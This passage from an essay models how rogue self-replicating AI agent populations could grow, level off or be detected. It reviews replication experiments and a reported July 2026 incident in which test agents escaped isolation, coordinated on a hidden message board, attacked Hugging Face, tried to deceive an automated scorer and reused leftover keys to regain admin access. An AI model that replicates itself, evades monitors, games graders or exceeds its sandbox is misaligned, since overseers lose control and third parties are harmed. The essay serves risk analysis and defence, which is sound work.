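A ban would backfire if enough lawful agents turned to crime instead of shutting down. Suppose there are 10,000 self-sovereign agents, 1,000 of which commit crimes, and a ban eliminates half of the criminals. The ban would leave more criminal agents than before if more than 500 of the 9,000 lawful agents (about 5.6%) turned to crime and survived.

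The comparison with drugs may exaggerate that risk. People who sell drugs still need to eat when the police close a market, and their customers still want drugs. An agent that loses its income may run out of computing time, and one that developers trained to obey the law might stop when told to. A ban would also save investigators time, because they could shut down any agent that lacked a responsible owner without having to prove it had committed a crime. But an agent determined to survive might well turn to fraud, and such agents would be the most likely to remain after a ban.

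Ball instead proposes giving every agent a persistent identity, like an American's Social Security number. Most agents would have to be traceable to a human user, who could be held responsible for them. Self-sovereign agents would have their own identities, which authorities could use to blacklist criminal agents and freeze their assets.

The system would need identities for people too, but Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech. A social media company could confirm that an account belonged to a human without learning who that person was. But Ball would not let anyone rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Ball would also restrict what self-sovereign agents could do in the physical world, for example by barring them from buying houses or operating bulldozers unless a human was accountable for them.

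One version would attach the identity to a whole family of models, so if some agents committed enough crimes, every self-sovereign agent running the same model could be blacklisted. Ball suggests this would give AI agents doing research at AI companies a reason to make their successors behave well. It would also punish lawful agents for other agents' crimes, which could push them out of the legitimate economy just as a ban would. Blacklisting individual agents avoids this problem, but a criminal agent could then try to start again under a new identity.

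In the growth equation, identity checks would mainly raise the loss rate of criminal agents and make it harder for them to rent new hosts. They would have much less effect on agents on hacked machines, which don't need accounts in their own names. They also wouldn't necessarily reduce the total population, because lawful self-sovereign agents still count as part of it, since no one controls them, and legal work could pay for more of them. Ball is trying to change how the agents behave more than how many there are. That might be reasonable if their numbers were sure to level off, but it would be risky if larger populations also became more capable.

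Ball admits that no one is close to building such a system, and doubts that the United States has the institutions to do it. The federal government may not be competent enough, and many Americans distrust national identity schemes. Ball still considers self-sovereign AI inevitable, and thinks a genuine loss of control is possible without something like this system.

One commenter on the essay disputes that inevitability, arguing that the people building dangerous systems keep saying only someone else can make them stop. Another points out that knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't make it right. Identity checks would help authorities respond after an agent had done something wrong, but would be much less useful against a first offence that did lasting damage.

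## What do experiments and incidents show, and how could observers tell which outcome is under way?

Whether investigators could keep a rogue population small depends on how often its attempts to add units succeed, how many units each success adds, and how long units last. Researchers have measured success rates, mostly against easy targets. They know less about how many units each success adds, and nobody has measured how long rogue agents would last on the open internet.

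### How often do attempts succeed?

In early 2025, no model seemed able to carry out replication from start to finish. Black and colleagues used RepliBench to test five leading models on the separate parts of replication and concluded that none posed a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many parts and were improving quickly. A model that can do each part some of the time may still rarely do all of them in a row. If replication took five steps and a model succeeded at each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

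In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether an agent could complete the full sequence of breaking into a server, copying a model's weights and software onto it, and getting the copy to answer requests (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Share that produced a working copy |
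|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only nine months later. But the 81% overstates how well a population started by Opus 4.6 would do. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The next generation would therefore consist of Qwen agents, which succeeded 19% of the time against the first server and only 6–9% against servers later in the chain.

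Breaking in was often easier than replicating. Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs but got a copy working in only six. Tests of hacking skill alone would have greatly overstated its ability to replicate.

Even a 6% success rate could be enough for growth if agents can keep trying. At that rate, an agent succeeds about once in 17 attempts. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts took no longer, an agent could copy itself within about 17 hours. R would be above 1 as long as the average agent lasted longer than that.

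This assumes an endless supply of servers like those in the test, which each had a known address, one easily exploited flaw, no defences and a suitable GPU. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with GPUs. If an agent needed a week to find each server, a 6% success rate would mean almost four months per new copy. Refusals would slow replication further. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 78% of runs at the third server, and if those runs count as failures, only six of 421 runs produced a working copy.

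Guan and colleagues tested many self-copying agents at once. In each of 15 runs, they released their worm from one machine into a closed network of 33 others and left it alone for a week. Agents took control of a machine in 44% of attempts, and 88% of the machines they controlled ended up running a copy. When an agent failed on a difficult machine, other copies tried it later with different approaches. By the end of the week, copies were running on an average of 20.4 machines, after about five generations of copying.

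The worm also exploited flaws published after its model was trained. Using public warnings about three of them, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Each newly announced flaw could therefore let such a worm infect new machines until their owners install the patch.

The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly as the worm ran out of easy targets. This fits a population approaching a ceiling, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling on the internet because only 33 machines were available, so even runaway growth would have had to stop within five or six doublings.

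Zhou and Freeman worked with much cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters set up a running model on eight of the nine types of device tested. In another test, the larger GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four out of five trials. Saxton (2026) explains in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the devices accepted connections without a password, and that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat these results as an upper bound. They also say they don't yet have a complete rogue replicator.

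Because of these simplifications, the tests give poor estimates of q, the chance that an attempt would succeed against an ordinary device. They are better evidence about the steps after a break-in. Installing and running a model on unfamiliar hardware used to look like a serious obstacle, but models can now do it fairly often.

### How much does a success add?

In Palisade's experiment, each success added one complete copy that could carry on without the copy that made it. After a single instruction from a person, an agent running Qwen3.6-27B started a chain that passed through four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

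The worm's copies were less independent. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to represent computers with GPUs, and copies on the others had to send their questions to a model running elsewhere. A population like this could be easier to suppress than one of the same size with more independent copies. Disconnecting one GPU machine might disable every copy that relied on it, though those copies could switch to another GPU machine if one was still running. In the main runs, a shared pool of chips outside the network supplied all the models. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

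Capturing one of the cheapest devices may add only a fraction of a working agent. Saxton reports that Anthropic's researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to take over another device would take three days, so a doubling time of days is plausible. If each agent needed 15 boxes, a population that appeared to have infected 150,000 boxes might have only 10,000 working agents.

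### What happened in the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what a large group of agents does without permission. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to take a hacking test called ExploitGym. The company meant to keep them apart, but one agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages in a service that supplied software to all of them. More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours.

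According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work so that they could deceive it.

The attack gives some support to Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that one agent's success can help every other agent. When an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, it posted them on the board. After another found a way into the company's servers, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to pursue it. OpenAI reports that agents eventually ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets.

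None of this shows that gains rise in proportion to the group's size, since 41 processes is not a large gain for 700 agents. The agents also installed only a script on those processes, which fetched and carried out their commands. The script extended the reach of existing agents without adding new ones.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the agents' ability to pooling their work and computing power. METR agrees that they reached some goals that a single long-running agent probably couldn't have. For instance, some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task but give the others useful information. But the agents also got in each other's way, and METR found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and OpenAI's version of the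 scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade.

Crawley and Tanaka count the incident as population growth by recruitment, because agents that were already running joined the group. By that measure, the population grew from one unit to about 1,200 in five days. But the supply of recruits depended on OpenAI. Participation rose when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and it dropped sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once and were not replaced, as they would have been in a population that could sustain itself. METR doesn't know why they stopped.

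Recruitment was also very selective. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, but a few refused because they considered it unethical. Some acted to stop others from transferring private data.

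The weights never left OpenAI's machines, as the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out, so OpenAI could shut everything down itself, but it took a while to do so. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, but they saw no need to stop the test. After the message board's host crashed, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, which also wiped the board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

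The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, 11 days after the new board appeared. A population that doubled every three days would grow almost thirteenfold in that time. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked down the weights, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outside companies couldn't monitor a rogue population this way, because they couldn't read its agents' reasoning.

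On 19 July, after earlier agents had been removed, agents running a different model found cryptographic keys the earlier ones had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access. A rogue population could leave similar resources behind, so even if every agent were removed, the next one to escape might get started more quickly than the first.

### How long would rogue agents last?

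The experiments with Palisade's agents and Guan's worm can't show whether a rogue AI population would level off or keep growing, because nobody was trying to remove the agents. Guan and colleagues' network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine had at least one planted weakness. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so a real security team might have found its copies easily.

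The missing loss rate matters because it determines whether the published growth rates could lead to a lasting population. Suppose a population doubles in T days when no units drop out. Each unit then adds (ln 2)/T others per day, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If units last L days on average,

R = 0.69 × L/T

The population can therefore sustain itself only if units last at least 1.44 times as long as the population would take to double without losses. If it would double every three days, units need to last about 4.3 days.

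Palisade's researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect a break-in. The table uses this as a rough guess for L and compares it with a much shorter and a much longer life.

| Doubling time without losses | R if units last 2 days | R if units last 10 days | R if units last 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.5 | 2.3 | 84 |
| 5 days | 0.3 | 1.4 | 51 |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 0.7 | 25 |

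Each of these lifetimes is plausible for some machines. A company that rents out GPUs might notice within hours that a customer's server was running somebody else's work. The owner of a TV box might never notice, and Conficker survived for years on computers that nobody looked after. A doubling time of days is therefore compatible with a population that dies out, grows slowly or grows very quickly.

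Defenders could look for large model files and heavy chip use. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B, for example, takes up about 119 gigabytes. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start new servers, so these signs may not stand out. The agents also set up their copies in different ways, which makes it harder to write one rule that catches them all.

Survival times of cryptojacking programs, which secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, could provide a better estimate. Like rogue agents, they use a lot of computing power and gain nothing from drawing attention to themselves. Crawley and Tanaka mention cryptojacking as a precedent for agents running on stolen hardware. The estimate would still not account for agents that respond to being discovered, for example by moving to another machine.

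Nobody has published what share of internet-connected GPU servers current models could break into, how much a rogue agent would earn over several months, or how the chance of adding a unit differs between groups of 16 agents and groups of 1,000. It is also unclear how many agents would try to spread. Palisade's researchers note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, though people could instruct agents to do it.

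### Could an internet-wide botnet appear within a year?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei forecast that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure with a persistent botnet within six to twelve months. The required growth rate isn't absurd. A population that started from one unit and doubled every 10 days, net of losses, would reach about 300,000 in six months, while one that doubled every 30 days would reach about 70. Whether the forecast is right depends on which doubling time is closer to the truth and on how many suitable machines the agents could find.

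The experiments give sceptics good reasons to doubt such a short timescale. Palisade's agents needed well-equipped servers with easily exploited flaws, the worm faced no defenders, and Zhou and Freeman still had no full replicator in October. An attack on the whole internet would also be hard to miss, and would probably provoke a much stronger response than a few thousand quiet agents would.

A botnet wouldn't need a capable model on every machine, however. In the Hugging Face attack, agents directed other computers with a short script. A thousand agents might similarly control a million ordinary machines. Amodei could therefore be right about the botnet even if the number of agents levelled off early. A very large botnet would not by itself prove that the agents were multiplying without limit.

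Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more worried about agents hiding inside an AI company. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) predicted at the end of August that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment there within six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group, while the company kept buying chips and training better models. In the growth equation, the agents would have a large supply of hosts without having to find vulnerable servers on the internet, and their loss rate would be very low, at least until somebody found them.

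Cotra bases this partly on how quickly agents' misbehaviour has grown in scale and ambition. Six months earlier, typical cases involved one agent editing a test so it would pass. But a trend based on a few dramatic incidents could easily mislead, and Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people. Some readers weren't convinced that the incident was so hard to prevent, and one asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the tests on computers with no internet connection.

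### How could observers tell the two outcomes apart?

Early growth looks much the same whether a population will level off or keep growing, as in the earlier example that started with 100 units and settled at 33,300. Crowding puts a population below the exponential curve by roughly the percentage of its steady level it has reached, so at 5% of that level it is only about 5% below the curve. If counts could be wrong by 20%, observers couldn't tell the two outcomes apart until the population had reached about a fifth of its steady level. In the example, that would take 44 weeks.

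Observers can learn more from whether the doubling time is rising, falling or steady than from the number of units. The table compares the same crowding example with steady growth of 10% a week and with Crawley and Tanaka's teamwork example, assuming one joint attempt a week.

| Units | Doubling time with crowding | With a constant growth rate | With teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.1 weeks | 6.9 weeks | 33 weeks |
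| 10,000 | 9.9 weeks | 6.9 weeks | 8.5 weeks |
| 20,000 | 17 weeks | 6.9 weeks | 7.0 weeks |

At 1,000 units, the population that will run away takes 33 weeks to double, so it looks by far the least dangerous. A shrinking doubling time is the clearest warning sign, but a constant one is not reassuring either, because it means nothing has begun to slow growth yet.

The doubling time can also shrink for other reasons. A better open-weight model or a newly discovered flaw in common software might speed up the growth of a population that would still level off. Better detection can make a steady population appear to grow. If investigators find 20% of units in January and 40% in March, the count doubles although the population hasn't changed. Observers would need to compare counts from the same group of networks over time and check whether growth keeps speeding up when no new models or flaws have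 appeared.

For agents that fund themselves, income per unit may give an earlier signal. In the $200 million niche described earlier, average income would fall from $40,000 a year to $20,000 as the population grew from 5,000 to 10,000 units. Investigators could estimate income from seized accounts and payments on public blockchains long before growth stopped. If income per unit stayed at $40,000 while the population quadrupled, growth would not be close to a limit set by income.

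Observers would have to compare income with costs, though. If an agent's income and the cost of running each copy both fell by half, the agent could still afford as many copies as before. Income also matters much less for agents on hacked machines. For them, the corresponding sign of crowding would be each agent capturing fewer machines per week as the easily hacked ones run out.

While R is below 1, investigators can estimate it from the size of clusters. A cluster consists of one escaped agent and all the units that descend from it, counted over the cluster's whole life. As with the disease spillovers described earlier, the average size is 1/(1 − R), so

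R = 1 − 1/(average cluster size)

An average of 5 implies an R of 0.8, and an average of 20 implies 0.95. If the average rose from 5 to 20 over a year, the agents would be getting close to sustaining themselves even if fewer had escaped and the total number had not changed.

The average cluster size would be hard to measure well. In the simplest random model, about half of all clusters never get beyond one unit, whether R is 0.8 or 0.95. The two cases differ mainly in a few very large clusters. With an R of 0.95 and 100 clusters, the measured average would typically be off by about 12. R could still be estimated to within about 0.03, but an error of that size matters near 1, because an R of 0.98 and an R of 1.01 lead to very different futures.

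Investigators would also find large clusters more easily than small ones, which would make their estimate of R too high. The estimate would be too low if they missed some members of each cluster or counted clusters that were still growing as finished. Descent could be difficult to trace because unrelated agents may run the same open-weight model. The formula no longer works when R is above 1, since some clusters never stop growing.

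### Could developers test for growth in advance?

Crawley and Tanaka want AI companies to look for a critical population before one appears by accident. One part of their proposal is "ecological red teaming" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A company would put groups of agents in a closed environment and measure how the chance of adding units changes with group size. It would also estimate how many units a success adds and how quickly people could shut the new ones down. It could then calculate the critical population from these figures.

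The other part is "population pacing", which means increasing the number of agents gradually and keeping it below the estimated threshold. Companies would repeat the tests for each new generation of models and share the results with whoever oversees them. Testing is now far behind use. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, but its published tests of groups on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16.

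Such tests would be expensive. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 128 agents succeed 16.3% of the time and need 20% to break even. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 380 joint attempts, or nearly 50,000 individual agent runs. Companies could save money by testing smaller groups and extrapolating, but the critical population is so sensitive to small errors that their estimate of it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

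Researchers also can't reproduce in a laboratory the losses that agents would suffer on the internet, but they can calculate how high those losses would have to be to prevent growth. If 1,000 agents succeed in 22% of joint attempts and a success doubles their number, defenders and friction together would have to remove at least 22% of them per attempt. Security teams could then judge whether that was realistic.

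It may be unclear how many agents to count as one population. OpenAI meant every agent in the July tests to work in isolation, so under a limit on group size, each would have counted as a population of one. About 1,200 of them formed a group anyway. To be safe, a company might have to count together all agents that could find a way to reach one another, including those working for different customers.

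The tests could cause an escape, since they involve asking hundreds of agents to spread. Guan and colleagues used four layers of containment, enforced from outside the machines the worm could reach. A test with thousands of more capable agents would need at least that much protection. OpenAI thought its test environment was secure until its agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

Population pacing would restrict only the companies that adopted it. It might prevent a group of 10,000 agents from escaping together, but it wouldn't stop people outside those companies from running as many copies of an open-weight model as they could afford. Companies could still test open-weight models in large groups before release, while they can keep the weights private.
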